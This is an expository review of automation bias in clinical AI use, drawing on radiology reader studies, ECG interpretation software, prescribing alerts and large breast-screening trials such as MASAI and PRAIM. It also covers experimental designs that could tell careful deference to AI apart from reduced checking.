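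A large experiment with radiologists suggests that people can give AI too little weight on average and still be misled by it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays, and sometimes showed them an AI's estimate. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but their performance did not improve on average.

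The researchers used cases that the same radiologist had read with and without the AI to fit a model of how people combine the two opinions:

log odds with AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × log odds without AI

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives a particular output for a diseased patient than for a healthy one. An ideal decision-maker gives the AI's evidence and their own view a weight of 1 each, after allowing for any overlap in what the AI and the radiologist have seen. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on the AI automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias as they define it.

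In the yes-or-no example, half the patients are ill, and a clinician who is right 80% of the time says "no", which puts the chance of disease at 20%. An AI that is right 90% of the time says "yes", which has a likelihood ratio of 9. The ideal decision-maker would move from 20% to 69%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights moves only to 34%. If that radiologist orders a scan whenever the chance exceeds 30%, and the AI is wrong, a seeded-error study would count the scan as a commission error, even though the radiologist trusted the AI too little.

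The radiologists also made a second mistake, which had the opposite effect. They treated the AI's output as fresh evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined, so they could count the same faint shadow twice. The fitted model had to include this mistake to reproduce how AI help backfired when the AI's estimate was uncertain. These weights are averages, and they varied between radiologists. They also describe responses to a real program that showed probabilities, and readers who see only "normal" or "abnormal" might weigh the AI's output differently.

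### The evidence was there to see

A clinician can check the patient's image or history for signs that a particular AI output is wrong, whereas the case for following the AI rests on average accuracy. Suppose a clinician who is right 80% of the time overall is right 95% of the time when the signs are clear, which is in 57% of cases, and 60% of the time in the rest. When this clinician disagrees with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the clinician is right 68% of the time if the signs are clear, but only 14% of the time if they are not. A clinician who kept their own answer when the signs were clear and followed the AI otherwise would be right about 93% of the time. Always following the AI would give 90%, the same as using the AI alone.

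The main reply to the claim that deference is rational is that a clinician has to look at the evidence to know whether deferring is rational in a given case. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had this reduced checking in mind when they defined automation bias. On their definition, a doctor who accepts a correct output without checking it shows automation bias even though the answer is right, while a doctor who examines everything, weighs the AI fairly and still reaches the wrong answer does not.

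In several experiments, missing evidence is unlikely to explain why participants followed wrong advice. The students in Skitka's flight simulation could have checked any false direction against their gauges at a glance. In the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists working without AI caught nearly all the cancers that the sham AI later called normal. Qazi and colleagues specified in their trial registration that the errors had to be ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

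But looking takes time, and looking less can also be sensible. The physicians in that trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. A doctor who trusts an AI to be right 98% of the time might reasonably spend those minutes on patients whose cases are difficult for the AI. Whether a doctor looks too little depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm an error would do, and what else the doctor could do with the time. Researchers change how often the AI is wrong when they plant errors.

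### Designs that tell the two apart

Researchers need experiments in which a reader who looks properly and then trusts the AI behaves differently from one who stops looking. Lowering the AI's stated accuracy does not separate the two, because a reader who hears that a program is unreliable may give it less weight, search harder or do both, and any of these would make the reader follow its advice less often. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up trial by Qazi's team, has the same limitation. Its cues raised scores, but physicians may have re-examined the flagged cases or simply discounted the flagged advice.

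Four other designs are more informative:

| What the researchers do | Reader who looks, then weighs the AI | Reader who looks less |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the same wrong output to cases with clear and with faint contrary evidence | Follows much less when the evidence is clear | Follows almost as often when the evidence is clear |
| Make some readers describe the contrary evidence before answering | Changes little | Follows less |
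| Record which parts of the image or file readers examine | Examines as much as when working alone | Examines less |
| Show the AI output before or after the reader studies the case | Reaches the same answer in either order | Follows more when the output comes first |

Case writers can control the strength of the evidence. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking experiment, each written case contained some details that fitted a wrong suggestion, but the details as a whole favoured the correct diagnosis. Researchers could write several versions of such a case, varying the amount of evidence against the same wrong suggestion. They would also need unaided readings of each version to check that clinicians find the evidence as clear as intended.

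Making readers describe the evidence is the most direct test, but it needs a comparison group that does the same without AI, because describing the evidence could improve anyone's answers. Describing it may also fail to help for reasons unrelated to AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which techniques meant to make medical students reconsider their first impressions did not reduce diagnostic errors.

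The total time a clinician spends on a case is a poor indicator of whether they examined the evidence. The interns tested by Staal and colleagues spent no less time on cases with a suggestion, yet they listed fewer alternative diagnoses. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took about 4% longer with the AI. Researchers can use gaze recordings to check whether a reader looked at the lesion. In written cases, they can hide test results behind buttons and record which ones each physician opens.

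Two pieces of evidence should support the same conclusion whichever comes first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Explanations from a language model had an especially strong effect when they came first. This order effect alone doesn't show which group is at fault. Those who see the AI first may be searching too little, or those who answer first may be clinging to their answers, as some of the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues seem to have done. An experiment that varied both the order and the strength of the evidence could distinguish these explanations. If seeing the AI first makes people search less, the order should matter even when the contrary evidence is plain, because they may never reach it.

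## Do clinicians behave in the clinic as they do in the study?

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared how radiologists judged the same 758 mammograms in routine screening and in a reader study. Half the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of the mammogram, and half stayed healthy. Radiologists at Sweden's Karolinska University Hospital had screened the women between 2010 and 2013. For the study, three breast radiologists read the images first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. Two of them read each mammogram, and if either saw something suspicious, two of the three discussed whether to call the woman back.

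| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists caught 75 more cancers than the original screeners, but they would have called back 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with the original screeners' six. At that rate, a screening programme would call back about 325 healthy women for every 1,000 women it screened, instead of 16.

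Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the difference to the proportion of cancers in the set. Nobody had told the readers that half the women had cancer, but they probably realised that cancer was common and began calling women back on weaker evidence. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. If half the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer. In screening, with six cancers per 1,000 women, her chance is about 6%. So a radiologist can reasonably treat the same shadow differently in the two settings.

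The study radiologists were also worse at distinguishing cancers from healthy breasts, so a lower threshold explains only part of the difference. Their d′, a measure of how well readers tell two groups apart, was about 1.3 without AI, compared with about 2.4 for the original screening. Radiologists with a d′ of 2.4 who lowered their threshold enough to catch 81% of the cancers would still have cleared about 94% of the healthy women, whereas the study radiologists cleared 67%.

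There are several possible reasons. The study radiologists had not done the original screening, and two of the three co-wrote the paper. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison and no information about symptoms or past biopsies. The comparison also favours the original screeners. When they called back a woman with cancer, she had tests and a diagnosis, but a slow-growing cancer they missed might not have come to light within two years, and then it would not have counted as a miss.

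### Two kinds of automation bias

The AI program had a threshold suited to screening, because researchers had set it to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. When the study radiologists used it, their sensitivity moved half the way to the program's and their specificity about two-thirds of the way. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues use this result to distinguish two kinds of automation bias:

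- Readers can drift towards the AI's threshold. They become more or less willing to call women back, so misses and false alarms change in opposite directions.
- Readers can follow particular errors, which adds mistakes of any sort.

The effect of drift depends on how strict readers are to begin with. The study radiologists were calling back a third of the healthy women, so moving towards the program's threshold meant becoming stricter and missing more cancers. The original screeners were already about as strict as the program. If they had used it, drift might have left their sensitivity unchanged or raised it slightly. An AI can therefore make radiologists miss cancers in an experiment with an enriched test set even if the same influence would not do so in the clinic. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think hospitals could use drift to make radiologists' thresholds more alike.

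It is harder to excuse radiologists for following particular errors by the AI. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. The AI failed to flag 118 of the 379 cancers, so the 39 newly missed cancers could make up at most a third of those it failed to flag. The radiologists may also have missed some of the 39 because their readings vary from one to the next.

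The radiologists rarely gave up a strong suspicion. They rated each mammogram from 1 to 5, and nearly all their changes from suspicious to normal were on mammograms they had first rated 3. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong changes were more common when the signs of cancer were subtle, but their figures don't clearly support this. The first reader dropped 29 of 100 suspicions involving architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, and only 8 of 100 involving calcium deposits. But most of the dropped distortions were in healthy women, and the changes lost six cancers with distortions and five with calcium deposits.

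### Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare

The Karolinska comparison involved different radiologists with different information, so it can't isolate the effect of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Laboratory experiments can isolate that effect. Kunar reports that in one by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did.

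In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine screening of 14 radiologists in the United States. The images had invented names and identification numbers. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. None reported recognising an inserted case before then. The added cases raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%, so screening still felt normal.

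Nine months after the last inserted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours.

| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms on healthy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine screening, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Poor image quality or invisible tumours can't explain most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

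The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect anyone's treatment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. A perfect comparison would be almost impossible. Radiologists would notice immediately if researchers added enough cancers to raise the prevalence in a clinic to even 10%, and a laboratory experiment with a prevalence of 1% would require thousands of normal mammograms.

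The study is relevant to the baseline miss rate, but it did not measure automation bias, although the mammograms carried marks from an older detection program. If radiologists in the clinic already miss many cancers without any AI, a false-negative output can change fewer correct readings into misses there than in the laboratory.

Few studies have tested the effect of prevalence, although it affects almost every reader study. *Systematic review: bias in imaging studies* (2012) searched more than 11,000 abstracts and found only three studies that had varied the share of patients with disease. In one, radiologists looked for blood clots in the lungs, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share of patients with clots rose from 20% to 60%. In the other two, by David Gur and colleagues, the share with subtle findings on chest X-rays ranged from 2% to 28%. The readers' ability to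 distinguish sick from healthy patients did not change significantly, but their confidence ratings did, as one would expect if prevalence mainly moves the threshold for calling a scan abnormal.

### Are radiologists better in the clinic or in the laboratory?

Finding more cancers in the laboratory doesn't necessarily mean reading better there, since calling back more women also tends to find more cancers. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had judged earlier in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035). They also differed less from one another there, so an experiment may exaggerate how much clinicians vary.

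Part of the clinic's advantage may have come from better information. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, note that radiologists in the study by Gur and colleagues had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. To make the comparison fairer, Soh and colleagues asked ten Australian screen readers to judge 200 mammograms that each had previously reported, under conditions as close as possible to their usual ones. When earlier mammograms were available, the readers' agreement with their old clinical reports was 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This was almost as high as the 0.77 agreement between two test readings of the same images. Without earlier mammograms, agreement with the clinical reports fell to 0.69.

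Sensitivity seemed higher in the tests than in the clinic, though not significantly. Case selection may have contributed, because Soh and colleagues deliberately included cancers that each reader had missed in the clinic but other readers had caught. Some of those misses were probably momentary lapses, and those readers would usually do better the second time, even if the second reading were also in the clinic.

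Even when a group behaves similarly in both settings, the individuals who do well in a study may not be the ones who do well in the clinic. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared the test scores of 83 American radiologists with their clinical records in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*. When the test of about 110 mammograms contained 15 fairly difficult cancers, radiologists with higher sensitivity on the test tended to have higher sensitivity in the clinic, with a correlation of 0.46 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.69). When it contained 30 cancers, the correlations were close to zero.

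The clinical records were also imprecise. Radiologists whose sensitivity the researchers could calculate had each read an average of 26 mammograms with cancer. For a radiologist with that many cases and the group's average sensitivity of 87%, the margin of error is about 13 points. This imprecision alone would weaken the correlations. Still, a hospital should be wary of using a seeded-error test to decide which of its radiologists are prone to automation bias, because performance on an enriched set is a poor guide to individual performance even without AI.

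### What else differs between the study and the clinic?

Access to a patient's history should weaken automation bias in the clinic. Earlier images and symptoms, which the AI may not have, can give a clinician good reason to overrule it. According to *Navigating the Spectrum*, most AI tools for chest X-rays analyse only the frontal image, while radiologists can also consult a side view. In that study of clinical use, the AI alone reported 1.7 times as many positive findings as the radiologists using it, so they must have rejected many of its findings.

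*Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* found that access to earlier mammograms made no significant difference to eight readers' accuracy for most types of cancer, but did improve it for architectural distortions (p = 0.006). Such distortions were among the signs that the Karolinska readers, who had no earlier images to consult, most often dismissed when they used the AI.

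Double reading can also protect patients, but much depends on whether both readers see the AI output. In the trial by Taib and colleagues, the median reader missed 29% of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag when working alone, and 61% with the AI. Suppose two such readers judge each mammogram independently and the hospital calls back any woman whom either finds suspicious:

| Who sees the AI output | Chance that both readers miss the cancer | Excess over two unaided readers |
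|---|---|---|
| Neither reader | 8% | – |
| One reader | 18% | 9 points |
| Both readers | 37% | 29 points |

Double reading cuts the 32-point excess that the trial found for a single reader by more than two-thirds if only one reader sees the AI output, but hardly reduces it if both do. Real readers are not fully independent, because a faint cancer is hard for both to see. Discussion can also lead them to drop a correct suspicion. In the Karolinska study, both readers saw the AI output, and its use led to a net loss in cancers detected despite double reading and discussion.

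Fatigue probably makes automation bias stronger in the clinic, where reading images is one part of a long day, but experiments can be tiring too. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (2014) examined earlier laboratory studies for changes during a reading session. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, readers took 9% to 23% less time per case by the end. In the three studies with the longest sessions, sensitivity fell or specificity rose. Readers may have been getting tired or adjusting to sets with an unusual number of abnormal cases.

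Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, studied almost three million readings from Norway's screening programme. They found that correct callbacks and false alarms both became less common further into a batch of mammograms. Radiologists who become less willing to call women back as a batch goes on may also more readily accept an AI's "normal" near the end, but the analysis did not test this.

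Time pressure should have a similar effect to fatigue, since a busy clinician can save time by trusting the AI. The Karolinska study set no time limit, but its radiologists' average time to double-read a mammogram still fell from 21 seconds to 13 with the program. They were also seeing the images for the second time, which may explain some of the change. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, negative consultations were no more common with a ten-second countdown than without it, so the effect of haste may be smaller than it seems.

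Familiarity with the tool could either increase or reduce automation bias. A radiologist who has used a program for a year has seen thousands of correct outputs, and may trust it more as a result. The radiologist may also know that it often misses a certain kind of tumour, and look for that kind with extra care. But in screening, women whose cancers were missed usually go home, and the radiologist may never hear of a cancer that surfaces a year or two later. Clinicians therefore have much more opportunity to learn about a program's false alarms than about the cancers it misses.

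Being observed probably makes people more careful, so studies may understate automation bias. Readers in an experiment know somebody will score every answer, and in an eye-tracking study they also know a camera is following their gaze. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues couldn't tell which cases in their ordinary work were tests, which may be one reason they missed more cancers than in the laboratory.

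Higher stakes should make clinicians check more in the clinic, because a wrong answer there can harm a patient. But false alarms also have consequences in the clinic that they don't have in a study. A woman called back unnecessarily may be frightened and have a biopsy, and screening programmes limit callbacks. Soh and colleagues cite Australian standards that aim to keep callbacks to about 10% of first screenings and 5% of later ones. A radiologist close to those limits has a reason to accept an AI's "normal" that readers in a study don't have.

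### The legal risk of disagreeing with an AI

Doctors can be sued for what they do in the clinic but not for their answers in a reader study. Several experiments with mock jurors suggest that overruling an AI can worsen a doctor's legal position. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed or chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied what they told participants about the AI.

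| What jurors heard about the brain scan | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its "normal" results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

In a case about a missed lung cancer, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

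In March 2026, the same research group published a second experiment, which varied how the radiologist had used the AI. Jurors read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding on a brain scan that an AI had correctly flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) if the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The jurors may have been responding to the extra reading, the radiologist's independent opinion, or both.

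These figures suggest that legal risk affects some errors more than others. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI's alarm is in a weak position in court, so the legally safest choice is to order another test. Grayson Baird raised this risk after the chest X-ray study by Bernstein and colleagues, and also said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a mistaken disagreement with AI "will be used against you". Legal risk should therefore lead to more commission errors on false-positive outputs in the clinic than in a study.

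An AI result of "normal" puts much less legal pressure on radiologists. A radiologist who disagrees with it and orders a scan faces little risk of a lawsuit over a missed disease. Agreeing with a wrong "normal" may offer a little legal protection, since 50% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the disease, compared with 56% when there was no AI. The difference is small, and a mock trial can't show whether it would change radiologists' behaviour.

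The mock jurors read short summaries, heard no arguments from lawyers, and did not discuss the case with one another. There are few real precedents to compare with their verdicts. Many doctors already worry about being sued, so the risk can influence them even if they don't know the research. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier survey of 2,000 American adults, which concluded that doctors who accept an AI's advice to use a non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. According to Bettelheim, the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could weaken the incentive to follow an AI's false alarms.

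### From 60 mammograms to 1,000 women

A simple calculation shows what a laboratory result could mean for a screening programme. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, that the AI misses 15% of the cancers, and that radiologists using it miss 32 percentage points more of those cancers than they would alone:

- The AI misses 6 × 0.15, or 0.9, cancers per 1,000 women.
- The radiologists miss an extra 0.9 × 0.32, or about 0.29, cancers per 1,000 women because of the AI.
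- The AI flags the other 5.1 cancers. To make up for the loss, radiologists have to catch 0.29 ÷ 5.1, or about 5.6 percentage points, more of these than they would alone.

The AI would therefore cause about one extra missed cancer for every 3,500 women screened, and a modest benefit on the other cancers would make up for that loss. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, sensitivity rose by 5.5 percentage points across all cancers, including any the AI missed, but the rise was not statistically significant.

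The number of cancers affects the size of the loss but not the gain needed to offset it. If *m* is the share of cancers that the AI misses and *x* is the excess share of those that radiologists miss, then:

gain needed on the other cancers = *m* × *x* ÷ (1 − *m*)

Six cancers per 1,000 women is a reasonable figure for Europe. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports 6.4 per 1,000 in one German group of 17,895 examinations. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a figure of only three or four per 1,000 for North America, where the same assumptions would give about 0.17 extra missed cancers per 1,000 women.

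The share of cancers that the AI misses matters much more to the balance of benefit and harm:

| Cancers missed by the AI | Extra cancers missed by radiologists, per 1,000 women | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 1.7 points |
| 15% | 0.29 | 5.6 points |
| 31%, as in the Karolinska study | 0.60 | 14 points |

If radiologists working alone already catch 90% of the cancers that the AI flags, the AI can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points. A 10-point gain would offset the loss at a 15% miss rate, but not at 31%. The Karolinska figure is high partly because it includes cancers diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram, some of which may not have been visible on it.

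The 32 points, from the trial by Taib and colleagues, are the least certain part of the calculation. Because cancer is so rare in the clinic, radiologists there would probably catch fewer of the AI's missed cancers without the AI than the 71% caught in the trial. Suppose they caught 50%. If using the AI made them miss the same proportion of those cancers as in the trial, their detection rate would drop by about 23 points instead of 32, and the extra missed cancers would fall from 0.29 to 0.20 per 1,000 women.

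Some of the 32 points may also reflect readers becoming stricter about whom they called back. Readers working alone in that trial called back most of the healthy women. Radiologists in a screening programme are already much stricter, so they have less room to become stricter still.

On the other hand, trust in the AI could increase the excess in the clinic. In the trial, 14 of the 20 mammograms that the program left unmarked showed cancer, so readers had good reason to look closely at them. In screening, an AI that misses 15% of cancers and clears 96% of healthy women would be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the women it cleared. Radiologists could easily stop searching those mammograms carefully. If they accepted every "normal", they would miss the 50% of the AI's missed cancers that they would have caught alone, or 0.45 cancers per 1,000 women. With double reading in which only one reader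 sees the AI output, the nine-point excess calculated earlier would mean about 0.08 more missed cancers per 1,000 women.

The benefit of the AI may also differ between the study and the clinic. The radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed cancers in routine screening that they or their colleagues could see in the laboratory. A correct AI mark could help radiologists catch many such cancers, so an AI may help more in the clinic than in an experiment where readers already expect half the women to have cancer.

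## How can automation bias be measured in actual clinical use?

Clinicians made decisions with the help of fallible software long before current AI, and many of the software's mistakes are still on file. For example, most modern electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, also print a suggested diagnosis for a doctor to confirm or correct. Instead of planting errors, researchers can reread old ECGs, find the ones the computer got wrong, and look up what the doctor concluded.

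*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) examined computer diagnoses made at 31 primary care centres in southern Sweden. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it and the related atrial flutter with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause bleeding. Over six months in 2016, the computer diagnosed one or the other in 988 patients. Specialists reread the ECG tracings and found that 89 of the diagnoses (9%) were wrong.

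The patients' records showed the primary care doctor's conclusion in 77 of those 89 cases. The doctor had accepted the computer's mistake in 36 (47%) and corrected it in 41. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the mistake, and ten went to an emergency department. None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, and five of them later received the correct diagnosis. In nine cases the doctor had consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the mistake every time.

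Hospital doctors accepted fewer mistakes. Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, found 382 patients whose ECGs the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. The doctors who ordered the ECGs failed to correct the mistake in 92 patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment and 90 had unnecessary tests. Doctors left 15% of the mistakes uncorrected in a later hospital study by Bae and colleagues, cited by Lindow and colleagues.

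These percentages are following rates, and nobody knows how many of the same tracings the doctors would have misread without the computer. About half of the wrong diagnoses in the Swedish study involved extra heartbeats, which also make the rhythm irregular and could mislead a doctor working alone. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Tsai and colleagues that did include unaided readings. When the computer was wrong, hospital residents misread 52% of ECGs with its diagnosis and 43% without it. If Swedish primary care doctors were similar, the computer caused only a minority of the mistakes they accepted.

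The Swedish study also covers only commission errors, because the researchers began with ECGs on which the computer had reported a problem. To find omission errors, they would have had to reread the ECGs of the other 12,000 or so patients and look for atrial fibrillation that both the computer and the doctor had missed.

### Prescribing alerts that doctors ignore

Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of prescribing alerts across the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). At two Saudi hospitals, software generated 4.4 million alerts, including 323 for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and clinicians overrode 95% of them, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

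Most overrides may be sensible, since many alerts warn of a risk that the doctor already knows about or that doesn't apply to the patient. But doctors also override alerts they should have heeded. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in American primary care, where doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Reviewers judged 158 of 496 sampled overrides (32%) inappropriate, and some of those patients were at increased risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the rate may differ for other clinicians. In an intensive care study by Wong, Amato and colleagues, inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug, according to CRICO, a malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals.

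Clinicians may learn from experience how often a warning is worth acting on, which would explain the contrast with ECGs. The Swedish ECG program was right in 91% of the cases in which it reported atrial fibrillation or flutter. A doctor who sees three alerts for every drug ordered would learn that few are worth acting on, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss the alerts that matter. The medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues may have obeyed so many false alerts because they had just been told that the system was highly accurate and saw only one alert per patient.

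Doctors who dismiss nearly every alert may still show automation bias by assuming that a prescription is safe when no alert appears. Studies of overrides can't detect this because they start from the alerts that appeared. Most also examine the alerts that doctors rejected, whereas commission errors occur when doctors accept wrong alerts.

Computer logs can also be a misleading record of what a doctor decided. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert prescribed the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Whether an override was appropriate is also a matter of judgement. In the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, partly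 because each study set its own criteria.

### What the large screening trials show

The best evidence on whether AI helps patients in practice comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. They used the AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and to help the radiologists detect cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

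| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial's results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. Sensitivity was significantly higher with the AI (p = 0.031), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. This is good evidence that any harm from automation bias did not outweigh the AI's benefits in this programme.

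The trial doesn't show how large that harm was. The 95% interval for the change in interval cancers runs from about 0.6 fewer to 0.3 more per 1,000 women. A loss of 0.29 cancers per 1,000, the figure extrapolated earlier from laboratory results, could have gone unnoticed if the AI helped radiologists find at least as many others. The published results don't separate cancers that the AI flagged from those it missed.

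The researchers are now preparing a comparison that could separate them. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, said in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare how radiologists performed on low-risk and high-risk mammograms with and without the AI. It is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the cancers the AI scored as low-risk should be similar in the two groups. If radiologists using the AI caught fewer of them, automation bias would be a possible cause.

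Another possible cause would be the lack of a second radiologist, if the AI's low scores sent those mammograms to a single reader. Comparing that reader with only the first of the two radiologists in the control group would help rule this out. The comparison would also include few cancers. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. If the AI gave 15% of them low scores, that would leave about 63 cancers in one group and 53 in the other. If radiologists caught around half of these, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 18 percentage points.

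PRAIM, the German study described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was even larger, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and called women back at about the same rate. The software analysed every mammogram but displayed its results only to radiologists who chose to use the AI viewer, so the researchers know which examinations the AI labelled "normal" in both groups.

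| Examinations labelled "normal" by the AI | At least one radiologist used the AI | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women called back, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

At the rate in the right-hand column, radiologists using the AI would have found about 36 cancers among these women, instead of 20. Automation bias could cause this shortfall if radiologists looked only quickly at examinations labeled "normal". But if they had stopped questioning the label, they should also have called back fewer of these women, and the radiologists using the AI called back slightly more. The researchers suggest that the label may reduce needless callbacks by exploiting automation bias, but these raw counts don't support that either.

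The two groups were also not comparable, because the radiologists could choose which viewer to use for each examination. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The main results are adjusted for this, but the counts in the table are not. The difference in cancers found is of borderline statistical significance. The counts also exclude cancers that everybody missed, which will become known only after two or three years of follow-up.

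### Four things to record for every case

To measure automation bias in practice, researchers need to know four things about each case:

- what the clinician would have decided without the AI
- what output the clinician saw
- what the clinician finally decided
- what was really wrong with the patient.

Existing studies usually lack at least one of these:

| Study | Judgement without the AI | Output shown | Final decision | Later truth |
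|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs in Swedish primary care | Unknown | Known | Known for 77 of 89 errors | Specialists reread the tracings |
| Prescribing alerts | Unknown | Known | Known, but sometimes misleading | Reviewers judge a sample |
| MASAI | Known only for other women | Not yet compared between groups | Known | Known after two years |
| PRAIM | Known for some examinations | Known | Known | Incomplete |

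In screening, missed cancers take time to identify because they are discovered only if they cause symptoms or appear at a later screening. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* found studies that had followed women for 12 or 24 months to count such cancers. Studies without this follow-up count only the cancers that screening detected, so they leave out those that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which are the cases most relevant to omission errors.

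### Recording a first impression

The most direct way to learn what clinicians would have decided alone is to ask them before they see the AI output. The German software did this for its "safety net", an alert about highly suspicious mammograms that appeared only after a radiologist had judged the examination normal. The radiologist could then accept or reject the alert.

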